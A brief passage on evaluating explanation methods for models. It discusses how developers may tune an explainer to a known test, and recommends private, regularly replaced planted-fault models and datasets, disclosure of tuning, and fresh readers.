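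Developers may tune an explainer to a test they know. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping some planted models and shifted data sets private and replacing them regularly. Developers can help by stating which metrics they optimised their explainer for and how many versions they tried. Tests with new readers and newly planted faults are harder to tune for, because the developer doesn't know in advance what the readers will have to find.
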